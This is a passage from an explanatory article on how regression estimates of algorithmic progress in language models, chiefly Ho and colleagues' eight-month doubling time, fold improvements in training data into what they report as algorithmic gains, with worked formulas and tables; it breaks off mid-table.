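# Regression estimates of algorithmic progress and the contribution of training data hidden in them

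## What does an estimate of algorithmic progress measure, and where does training data come in?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the improvement over time in the performance developers get from a given amount of computation. To estimate its speed, researchers collect the training computation, release date and some measure of performance for many past models, then work out how much of the improvement growing computing budgets explain. They publish the rest as algorithmic progress. The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the computation required for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

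Developers also changed their training data during those years. They gathered far more text, threw out more of the bad text, and later began using other models to write some of the training text. An estimate that credits algorithms with all the progress not explained by computation may therefore include a good deal of progress in data.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions over a large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released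 in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* puts its training text at about 300 billion tokens, which gives a training compute of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

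These numbers are meaningful only for a particular test text. Pachocki's use OpenAI's internal codebase, and he cautions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would look misleadingly weak on it because of their training data.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. The standard one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

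L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss per token. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the error from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the error from having finite training text. A and B set the sizes of these errors, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If β were 0.3, doubling the number of tokens would multiply the data term by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81.

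D only counts tokens, so a billion tokens of spam and a billion tokens of textbook prose enter the formula as the same number. Any difference in their effect on the model has to show up in the fitted constants or in the error of the fit.

### From a better score to a multiple of compute

Falls in loss and rises in exam marks are measured in different units, so researchers convert both into compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe how to measure what they call the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers train one model without the innovation, using compute C in the best way available, and another with the innovation and the same C. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the second model's better performance. The gain is C′/C. If the old method would have needed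 5 × 10²² FLOP to match what the new one does with 10²², the gain is 5.

One can also make the comparison in the other direction, by measuring how far compute can fall while performance stays the same. An innovation that halves the compute needed then has a gain of 2. Anson Ho, the lead author of the eight-month estimate, points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 models may differ from the compute 2024 methods save in matching 2020 models. The chosen level of performance can also change the estimated halving time, by as much as a factor of ten in an image-recognition example he cites. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) partly address this by writing the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that an innovation can be worth little in a small run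 and a great deal in a large one.

Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If methods have become five times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10²³ FLOP today has an effective compute of 5 × 10²³ in 2020 terms. The doubling time is how long efficiency gains take to match a doubling of training compute. A doubling time of T months means efficiency grows by a factor of g = 2^(12/T) a year, so eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8×. Conversely, T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, so a tenfold gain every year means a doubling time of 3.6 months. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a doubling time of 16 months for image classifiers, or about 1.7× a year.

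Researchers calculate a doubling time from two regression slopes. Suppose that, across many models, performance rises by a for every unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and by b for every year that passes at constant compute. Doubling the compute then adds a × ln 2 to performance, so a × ln 2 / b years at constant compute add as much as one doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) use this formula in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Researchers can count compute, but the passing of time doesn't itself improve performance, so b stands for whatever developers were doing differently from one year to the next.

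### What goes into the remainder

Two OpenAI models provide an example, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from August 2025. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho, who works at the research institute Epoch AI, notes that the two used the same amount of training compute but that the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports MMLU scores of 80.4% to 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among earlier GPT models to estimate how much compute an older-style model would have needed to do as well. Ho then divides that by the compute gpt-oss-20b used and spreads the ratio over the years between the two releases. This gives a gain of 2 to 5× a year, which compounds to between 32× and about 3,000×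 over five years.

These two models differ in much more than their dates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes a mixture-of-experts design in which each token passes through only 3.6 billion of the network's 20.9 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, a compute budget equal to GPT-3's would be enough to train this model on some 15 trillion tokens, around fifty times as many as GPT-3 had. The training text also differed. *gpt-oss-20b*, a third-party summary of the model's documentation, reports an emphasis on science, mathematics and coding, followed by reinforcement learning that trained the model to reason before it answers. Ho's calculation uses only compute, score and date, so the effects of all these differences go into a single yearly factor.

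A regression over hundreds of models averages out the quirks of any one pair, but it has the same structure as a comparison between two models. Its estimate of algorithmic progress is a residual, the improvement over time that the measured inputs don't explain. That residual includes gains from better training data unless the researchers recorded some property of the data and included it in the regression as a separate input.

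People disagree about what should count as algorithmic progress. In a LessWrong discussion of how fast cheaper models catch up with older ones, one participant gave three reasons why a high estimate might be too high. Later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, test questions leak into training text, and later models more often have reasoning training. The person who replied accepted the first two reasons but not the third, arguing that adopting a better method is progress. Nobody wouldCOMPLAIN, on this view, if later models were more likely to use the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The same person did allow that reasoning models use more compute on each answer, which may make the comparison unfair. Tuning to benchmarks matters most for the question of training data, because developers do much of it by choosing the training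 text.

### Four meanings of "data"

Part of the confusion comes from the word, which covers at least four things in this literature.

Training data enters most plainly as the number of tokens, D in the scaling law. This number has grown from GPT-3's 300 billion to the tens of trillions that Construction Physics reports for the largest current models. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so more tokens also mean more compute. A regression that includes either tokens or compute therefore counts this growth as scaling and keeps it out of the residual, to the extent that its formula is right.

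Separately, developers have improved data quality through filtering and deduplication. According to *From Data to Device* (2026), they used to pick sources they trusted, but now they crawl the web broadly, score pages automatically, and keep coherent, factual and educational text while dropping low-quality or redundant material. The effect can be sizeable even between two modern datasets. *AutoData* (2026) cites the NanoChat speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed benchmark score as fast as possible. Switching the training text from one filtered collection, FineWeb-Edu, to another, ClimbMix, cut the time by roughly 27%. If compute fell in proportion to time, the change of text alone produced a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. A token count would show at most that the second run needed fewer tokens, not why it did.

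The gain from training data also depends on how closely the data resemble the test. Davidson and colleagues looked at a large model that its developers had trained further on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. They estimated that the same text produced a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. The exact values are rough because they come from other people's published results, but that doesn't explain a more than tenfold difference. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, defines data quality in similar terms in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), where high-quality data are data aligned with the tasks that people care about.

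In practice, removing junk from a dataset and making it resemble a test happen together. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, contrast OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with the recent UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model's performance. Performance here means performance on some set of tests, so such a filter removes junk and also makes the collection more like those tests. It makes little sense to speak of data quality without naming a test. Loss is an awkward measure for the same reason, since a model will do well on text like its training text. Patel and Han scored their models on benchmark questions instead.

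Synthetic and distilled data come from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the older model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a more than thirtyfold gain in compute efficiency. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and if BERT's training compute is counted too, the first student saves none. Ho notes that researchers usually count only the student's compute, so the teacher's contribution ends up in the residual. He adds that distillation fits badly with the idea of effective compute in any case, because it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but does not let a developer whose largest run was 10²⁵ FLOP reach higher capabilities with the same compute. *A Rosetta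 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also warns that distillation and synthetic data, as uncounted sources of compute, may heavily influence its fitted relationship between compute and capability.

The category may also include reinforcement learning. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, treats it as a way of manufacturing data. Developers use compute to generate many attempts at a problem, pick out the good ones with an automatic checker, and train the model to produce those.

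A token count measures only one of these four, the number of tokens. Ten billion tokens count the same whether they are raw text, filtered text, exam-style questions or a stronger model's answers.

### The dispute over the name

Epoch AI's 2024 summary of the eight-month estimate defined algorithmic progress as better model architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust parameters during training) and other algorithmic innovations that reduce the compute required. The definition did not mention data. Two years later Ho, who had used the term himself, called it "probably a bit of a misnomer". He now prefers "software progress", which he defines as reaching the same capability with less training compute through better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI's page on the subject is titled *AI software progress*.

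Others use different terms or definitions. Millidge objects to the old label, arguing that few recent improvements were algorithmic in any strict sense. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" narrowly, to mean architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and the balance between parameters and tokens. They mention data selection as a further source of efficiency but ran no experiments on datasets. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less data as well as less compute.

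"Software progress" is a more accurate label than "algorithmic progress" for what the regressions measure, because it doesn't imply that the effect of algorithms has been isolated. Before treating an eight-month doubling time as the pace of discovery in model design, a reader also needs to know whether the residual includes improvements in training data, whether their contribution can be separated out, and how large it is. The historical record might contain plenty of data progress but lack the information to separate it from everything else that changed in the same years. Its size would then have to come from experiments that change the data and the training method one at a time.

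## How does the best-known language-model regression treat the training data?

Ho and colleagues arrived at their eight-month figure by adding the calendar year to the scaling law. Their equation predicts a model's loss on a standard test text from its parameter count, token count and publication date. It includes the training data only as a number of tokens, so the coefficients on the date would absorb most of any improvement in data quality.

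### Adding the year to the scaling law

The starting point is the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Ho and colleagues assume that, as methods improve, each parameter and each token does the work of more than one from an earlier year. They therefore define an effective number of parameters and an effective number of tokens:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are growth rates. If β′ were 0.7, a model published a year after Y₀ would get as much out of one billion tokens as a model published at Y₀ got out of two billion.

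Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives the equation they fit:

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here α_year is α′ × α_param, and β_year is β′ × β_data. The exponents α_param and β_data describe the effect of using more parameters or more tokens, while the coefficients α_year and β_year describe the effect of time passing with both counts fixed. Every model published on a given date gets the same benefit from that date, whichever laboratory trained it. This assumption could bias the doubling time if the laboratories with more compute also had better data.

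The doubling times follow from the four coefficients. Effective data double when β′(Y − Y₀) reaches ln 2, and the same reasoning applies to parameters, so

T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2

T_N = (α_param / α_year) × ln 2

Compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the other two growth rates. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, which gives

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

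The published coefficients are α_param = 0.083, α_year = −0.001, β_data = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038. Dividing 0.030 by 0.038 and multiplying by 0.693 gives a T_D of 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. At that rate effective data grow about 3.5-fold a year. The parameter side contributes almost nothing, since effective parameters shrink by about 1% a year. Adding the two growth rates, 0.038/0.030 and −0.001/0.083, gives about 1.25, so T_C also comes to 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months, the median over many refits to random resamples of the models, so a calculation from rounded coefficients needn't match it exactly.

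Taken literally, the fit implies that practically all algorithmic progress came from better use of data, but the coefficients can't support a conclusion about datasets.

### The models and the choice of equation

The collection contains more than 400 language models, drawn from around 200 papers and from 25 evaluations that Ho and colleagues ran. The test texts are WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are made from Wikipedia articles and share one test set, and Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. The equation needs each model's perplexity per token, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size, which were available for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. To stop a few papers from dominating the result, Ho and colleagues used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

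Most of these models are small by current standards. Around 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and the top of that range is about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute. The sample contains 103 transformers and 127 other networks, mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, along with models that look up documents, compressed models and a few other types, because they expected them to scale differently. The uncounted compute of teacher models is therefore not a large part of this residual, though it may be in later estimates.

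The authors considered 15 versions of the equation. In some, only the parameter term or only the data term improves with time. Others have separate constants, exponents or rates of progress for each test text, or exponents that change over the years. They combined each version with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, making 90 specifications. They chose among these using leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one model from the sample, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

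Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test text and shares everything else. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted slightly better, with a mean squared error of about 0.042 against 0.048, but it had two more parameters and gave a different rate of progress for each test text instead of a single one. The preferred version also sets the irreducible loss E to zero, because the sample was too noisy to estimate it. Leaving E out doesn't matter much, since including it gives a doubling time of 5.4 months, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 10.8 months.

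Replacing N and D with a single compute figure changes the estimate far more, giving doubling times of one to five months. The authors reject this version because it ignores the balance between N and D. It would predict the same performance for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens as for a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens.

### The estimate and its revisions

The often-quoted central estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3, comes from the preprint that Ho and colleagues released in March 2024. They corrected errors in their data before publishing the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the same equation then gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The "approximately every 8 months" in the published abstract fits a different calculation, which pools the estimates from the various versions of the equation and gives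 a median of 7.5 months and a range of 1.7 to 22.5. One passage in the paper labels that range a 95% interval, but the abstract's 90% is probably right, because an appendix gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same calculation.

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reports a further correction after Parker Whitfill, co-author of a newer estimate of the same kind, found a bug in the code. Ho says the bug didn't change the numbers very much. He now gives the result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. He recalculated the interval on updated data and notes that it is wider than the one in the original paper. The interval corresponds to doubling times of about two to 20 months.

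With an interval that wide, long extrapolations are unreliable. Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. That figure assumes a doubling time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 doublings in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. A doubling time of 6.1 months gives about 210,000, and the preprint's 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The two ends of the 90% range for the pooled estimate give 28 and roughly 10¹⁹. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very short doubling times.

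They also point out that no pair of models in their sample shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Such a pair would be hard to find, since few early researchers trained language models with enough compute for later models to match them using so much less. They add that the gain may depend on scale, which Gundlach and colleagues later explored in experiments.

A more direct check, based on later models that matched the perplexity of an earlier one, gave slower progress. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a more recent model, the figure was 16.6 months. Both estimates lie inside the pooled interval, though each depends on a handful of models and on the level of performance chosen. In the preprint, the same method gave 5.9 months for GPT-2's level of performance.

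### How the paper divides up the credit

Ho and colleagues also ask how much of the fall in perplexity between particular pairs of models came from scaling and how much from algorithms. The equation isn't a simple sum of contributions, since the value of a better method depends on how large the model already is, so they use Shapley values, a way of dividing joint winnings that comes from game theory. One changes the inputs from the older model's values to the newer model's in every possible order, and averages the improvement that each input brings. A selection of the published shares looks like this:

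| Comparison | More parameters | More tokens | "Data efficiency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 48.1% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
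| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network with a better memory, and Gopher is a large model from 2021. The published table omits parameter efficiency because its share was almost always zero. The authors conclude that scaling accounts for 60 to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40%. They describe the individual shares as illustrative because those shares rest on point estimates alone.

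Two columns of this table concern data. "More tokens" is the effect of larger datasets, which the authors count as scaling. "Data efficiency" is the part of the data term that falls with the date, which they count as algorithmic progress. Neither column shows what better text contributed.

### What the equation records about the training data

The regression includes the token count D. Its constants A and B differ between the three test texts to adjust for some texts being harder to predict than others. For a given test text, A and B are the same for every model, whatever data its developers used for training.

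The equation predicts the same loss for any two models with equal N, D, date and test text. An experiment that Ho and colleagues cite in an appendix suggests how much the choice of training text can matter. Researchers rebuilt a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on different collections of the same size. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, a fall of 32%. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by around 10%. At that rate, the change of text alone matched about 3.7 years of progress. WikiText is made of Wikipedia articles, so much of the gain presumably came from learning Wikipedia's style and subject matter, and a different test might have shown a smaller gain.

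Even the quantity of data is less straightforward than it looks. Developers often make several passes, or epochs, over the same text, and some papers report between 100 and 1,000. In their main fit Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the dataset and ignore the repeats. For a model trained for 100 epochs, 6ND then understates the actual training compute by a factor of 100. The authors tried other definitions, with these results:

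| Meaning of D | Median doubling time (months) | 95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset (main fit) | 6.1 | 2.6 to 14.8 |
| Tokens processed, including repeats | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 |
| The same, assuming one epoch where the number is unknown | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 |
| Tokens processed, with repeats worth less | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 |
| The same, assuming one epoch where the number is unknown | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 |

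A negative doubling time means that efficiency declined in some of the refits. The rows that make no assumption about unknown epochs leave out around 100 models, so the sample changes along with the definition. There is good reason to distrust the plain count of tokens processed, because a model learns very little from reading the same text for the hundredth time. The paper uses dataset size instead, for simplicity, and describes a definition with diminishing returns as also feasible. The ranges overlap so much that none of the alternatives contradicts the main result, but the median still changes by more than a factor of three with the way tokens are counted.

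The date coefficients also absorb changes in how models are tested. Splitting words into smaller pieces can lower perplexity by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged network, and cleaning up formatting quirks in WikiText-103 lowered it by about 10% in one case. Models have also become able to use longer stretches of preceding text. The paper estimates, very roughly, that this reduced loss by 10 to 60% of the amount that algorithmic progress did, though it counts longer context as partly algorithmic progress. Adding a term for vocabulary size changed the doubling time only slightly, to 5.5 months, so differences in word-splitting, at least, don't seem to drive the result.

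### Which text the models had seen

Each benchmark comes with a training split, which is text from the same source as the test text that researchers may use to train their models. A model trained on the WikiText training split has an advantage over one trained on general web text, because it learns from Wikipedia articles and is then tested on other Wikipedia articles.

Ho and colleagues classified their models by which parts of the benchmark were in the training data. About 2% were trained on neither the training split nor the test split, about 85% on the training split only, and about 13% on both. Applied to 231 models, these percentages come to roughly 5, 196 and 30. Ho and colleagues don't say why some models were trained on the test split, but perhaps it was because large web collections often contain Wikipedia.

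A model trained only on WikiText-103 counts toward the 85%, and so does one trained first on a large web collection and then further on the WikiText split. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many models were trained on web text. The sample includes models with such further training, and for them D is generally the sum of both datasets. The appendices give neither the number of models of each type nor a breakdown by year.

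Ho and colleagues say that early models often learned only from the benchmark's training split, while later ones generally learned from a larger collection first. They expect this shift to have a minor effect on their estimate because most of their sample is of the later type. That is a little hard to reconcile with a sample in which more than half the models are not transformers and 85% had seen the training split but not the test split. Readers can't check the claim because the paper gives no yearly count.

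It is also unclear which way the shift would bias the result. Moving from the benchmark's own training split to general web text makes the training text less like the test text, which would raise perplexity at a given budget and make progress look slower. Later developers began to include Wikipedia in their web collections, which would have the opposite effect. GPT-2, for instance, was released between these two changes, and its training text did not include Wikipedia. Its perplexity on WikiText is therefore worse than it would otherwise have been, and a later model could beat it at equal N and D just by including Wikipedia. In the regression, that improvement would look like progress between the two publication dates.

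Refitting the equation to the 85% alone gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6. This is close to the main result, so models that had seen the test set are probably not responsible for the fast pace. The implications for data quality depend on the missing count. If nearly all the models in the 85% learned only from the benchmark split, their training text hardly changed over the years, and the refit comes close to measuring non-data progress. It would then be evidence that better data explain little of this estimate. If many of them also learned from ever better web collections, the refit contains the same mixture as the original. Either way, the interval is wide enough to allow a sizeable contribution from data.

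### Why "data efficiency" does not measure data quality

The paper uses "data efficiency" for anything that shrinks the data term, B/D^β_data, over time, whatever the cause. The cause could be better text, a training method that lets a model learn more from the same text, or a test procedure that favours newer models. Better text could instead shrink the parameter term, if cleaner examples let a smaller network reach the same loss, and the paper would then call the gain parameter efficiency.

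The label "data efficiency" fits the transformer badly, because the transformer is a network design and adopting it doesn't change the training text. Yet in the table of shares, 32% of the improvement from the 2012 recurrent network to the 2018 transformer goes to data efficiency and practically none to parameter efficiency. When Ho and colleagues gave transformers a separate term in the equation, they estimated that the design was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute for the largest models of the time (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5).

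Adding that term also distorted the split between parameters and data. In the new fit, α_year is −0.048 with α_param at 0.117, and β_year is 0.052 with β_data at 0.018. Taken literally, these estimates imply that each year developers made their parameters a third less effective and their data 18 times more effective, which is implausible. The 90% interval for α_year runs from −0.077 to 0.018, so the sample barely constrains the parameter side of the split.

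A calculation with the main fit's coefficients shows why. For the smallest model and dataset in the sample, at the reference date, the equation gives a parameter term of about 2.47 and a data term of about 2.21 on WikiText-103. With the published yearly coefficients, a year of progress lowers the loss by 0.080, all of it through the data term. Setting β_year to zero and α_year to 0.033 lowers the loss by the same amount, all through the parameter term. The two sets of coefficients predict the same loss a year later, although the first attributes all the progress to data efficiency and the second to parameter efficiency. Results from models of other sizes could in principle be used to distinguish the two, but only if the sample were large and clean enough.

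In Ho and colleagues' cross-validation, the date helps to predict a model's loss, but it hardly matters for prediction which term of the equation the date acts on. One of the 15 versions of the equation allows progress only in the data term, and another allows it only in the parameter term. At the best regularisation strength for each, their mean squared errors on held-out models are 0.0467 and 0.0461. The preferred version, which allows progress in both terms, has an error of 0.0468. A comparable version with no progress over time does clearly worse, at 0.0629.

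The estimate of total progress is more robust than its split between the parameter and data terms. Across 1,000 refits to resampled data, α_year tended to be high when β_year was low and vice versa, and their sum was positive in about 95% of cases. But the total still depends partly on the split. In the small calculation above, moving all the progress to the parameter term without changing the exponents would lengthen the doubling time from 6.6 months to about 21, because the parameter exponent is larger. A real refit would also adjust the exponents, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but the effect may partly explain why the intervals are so wide.

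Ho has since warned against relying on the split. In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he notes that the original decomposition attributed most progress to data efficiency, which is consistent with the view that better data drive most software progress. But he considers this weak evidence because the intervals are very wide and small changes to the optimisation (the numerical search for the best-fitting coefficients) sometimes led the fit to attribute most of the gains to parameter efficiency instead. The overall rate of progress seemed much more stable to him.

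Ho and colleagues give the same warning in a more general form in the paper's limitations section. They write that lower data requirements could come from better data or from better algorithms, and that "our model is not equipped to distinguish between these effects". In their preprint, they stated more explicitly that the headline number, the measured fall in compute requirements, includes improvements in data quality as well as in algorithms, and they left the proportions to future research.

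## Why can the regression not tell better data from better algorithms?

The equation used by Ho and colleagues has a single growth rate for everything that makes a training token more useful from one year to the next, so it combines the effects of better text and better methods. They describe this limitation, which a larger sample would not remove. Researchers could record the quality of every training set, but the two effects would still be hard to separate because developers have usually introduced new datasets and new methods at the same time.

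### One growth rate for two causes

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) writes the equation's data term as B/(D × q_D)^β. The unobserved factor q_D multiplies D to give Ho and colleagues' effective data.

Nothing in the equation requires q_D to have a single cause. One can write it as a factor for the text multiplied by a factor for the method, each growing exponentially:

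D_eff = D × q_data × q_alg

q_data = exp(g_data(Y − Y₀))

q_alg = exp(g_alg(Y − Y₀))

Multiplying the two exponentials adds their growth rates, so

D_eff = D × exp((g_data + g_alg)(Y − Y₀))

and the date coefficient in the fitted equation is β_year = β_data × (g_data + g_alg). The published coefficients put the sum in brackets at about 1.27 a year. Perhaps the text supplied all 1.27 and the methods nothing, or the other way round, or each supplied half. The text could even have improved at a rate of 2.00 while the methods got worse at 0.73. All these histories give the same predicted loss for every model in the sample, so no measure of fit can favour one over another. Statisticians say that the two growth rates are not identified.

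The regression cannot separate q_data from q_alg because the two factors only ever appear multiplied together. An infinite sample of the same kind would give a perfect estimate of their combined growth but no information about either one separately. This is a harder obstacle than the unstable split between the parameter term and the data term, because results from models of other sizes could in principle settle that split.

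If better text also shrinks the parameter term, that term has a hidden data factor too. There are then four growth rates, but the fit estimates only two sums, one for each term.

### From a share to a doubling time

If outside evidence did show how much of the gain came from data, correcting the doubling time would be easy. Let T be the measured doubling time, so that effective compute grows at a rate of ln 2 / T. If data supply a share s of that growth, non-data progress supplies (1 − s) × ln 2 / T, and its own doubling time is ln 2 divided by this rate:

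T_non-data = T / (1 − s)

With the preprint's 8.4 months and a share of one half, non-data progress takes 16.8 months to double effective compute. Other shares give the following:

| Data's share of the log gain | Non-data doubling time if T = 8.4 months | Non-data doubling time if T = 6.1 months | Non-data gain per year if T = 8.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 2.7× |
| 0.25 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 2.1× |
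| 0.5 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 1.6× |
| 0.75 | 33.6 | 24.4 | 1.3× |
| 0.9 | 84 | 61 | 1.1× |

Data's share of the gain has to be measured on a log scale, because efficiency gains multiply. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023. If data supplied half of it, data and methods each contributed a factor of about 150, since 150 × 150 is roughly 22,000. Dividing 22,000 by two to get 11,000 would credit data with only a factor of two, which is 7% of the log gain.

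The doubling time rises steeply as s approaches one, so a modest disagreement about s matters more when s is large. For the 8.4-month estimate, raising s from 0.1 to 0.25 lengthens the doubling time by less than two months, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 lengthens it by more than four years.

The share can also be negative. For instance, the early move from Wikipedia articles to general web text may have made the data worse for the WikiText test. If data had held progress back by a quarter of the measured log gain, s would be −0.25 and non-data progress would have doubled effective compute every 6.7 months, faster than the headline figure. The usual assumption that removing data's contribution must make algorithmic progress look slower is reasonable for benchmark scores but less safe for perplexity on an old test text.

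The rule assumes that T is correct, so all the uncertainty in T carries over to the result. If s is one half, the preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months becomes 9.0 to 28.6 months, and this doesn't account for uncertainty in s.

### When better text does not act like more text

So far we have assumed that better data act like a larger number of tokens, with the same multiplier for every model. Better data might instead change the exponent β, so that loss falls faster with each additional token.

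Suppose that better text raises β from 0.30 to 0.33, and measure D relative to some small reference dataset. Matching D units of the new text would then take D^(0.33/0.30), or D^1.1, units of the old, so each new token is equivalent to D^0.1 old ones. The new text brings no gain at the reference size, but the ratio rises to about two at a thousand times that size and about four at a million times. Data's share of progress therefore depends on the size of the training run, and no single s describes it. A regression with one constant growth rate would still return a single number, an average weighted towards the sizes common in the sample. Ho makes the related point in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that fitting a scaling law in effect averages the rate of progress over different levels of performance.

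The historical sample is a poor guide to whether a new recipe of algorithms and data changes how much extra compute helps. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues report that versions of the equation with altered or changing exponents accounted for 88 to 91% of the variation in held-out results, about as much as the preferred version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates a combined capability score to the logarithm of training compute in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with its own recipe. The slopes are 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. These differences are a small hint that the recipe may change the benefit of extra compute, but each slope rests on only four models and the paper has no explanation for the low one.

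Better text could also lower the floor of the loss curve. If the training text differs from the test text, some error may remain however much of it a model trains on, and text closer to the test text would remove part of that error. Suppose better text lowers the loss by 0.05 for every model, with β at 0.30. For a model whose data term is 0.20, this has the same effect as training on 2.6 times as many tokens of the old text. For a larger run whose data term has fallen to 0.10, it has the same effect as training on ten times as many. Once the data term is down to 0.05, no amount of the old text can match the new, and the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. The rule T/(1 − s) does not apply in that case, because no finite doubling time describes the gain.

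Ho and colleagues' equation has no floor that changes with the date, so an improvement of this kind would end up in the date coefficients. It would be hard to detect in their sample anyway. When they added a floor to the preprint's fit, they estimated it at practically zero for WikiText-103, with an interval reaching up to 0.25.

Finding that an exponent had changed would not reveal whether data or methods changed it, because methods change exponents too. Ho and colleagues note, for example, that recurrent networks and transformers scale differently. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing small models with large ones if data changed only the exponent and methods acted only like extra tokens.

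### If researchers had recorded every dataset

Even if a regression included accurate scores for the quality of each model's training text and for its architecture, whether it could separate their effects would still depend on which combinations of the two developers had tried.

In a simplified history, developers release a new dataset and a new architecture in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and always use the latest of each. The entries below are gains over the 2019 combination, in doublings of effective compute:

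| | 2019 dataset | 2021 dataset | 2023 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019 architecture** | 0 | not tried | not tried |
| **2021 architecture** | not tried | 2 | not tried |
| **2023 architecture** | not tried | not tried | 4 |

The record consists of the diagonal. Each step along it brings two doublings, and any division of those two between data and architecture fits perfectly:

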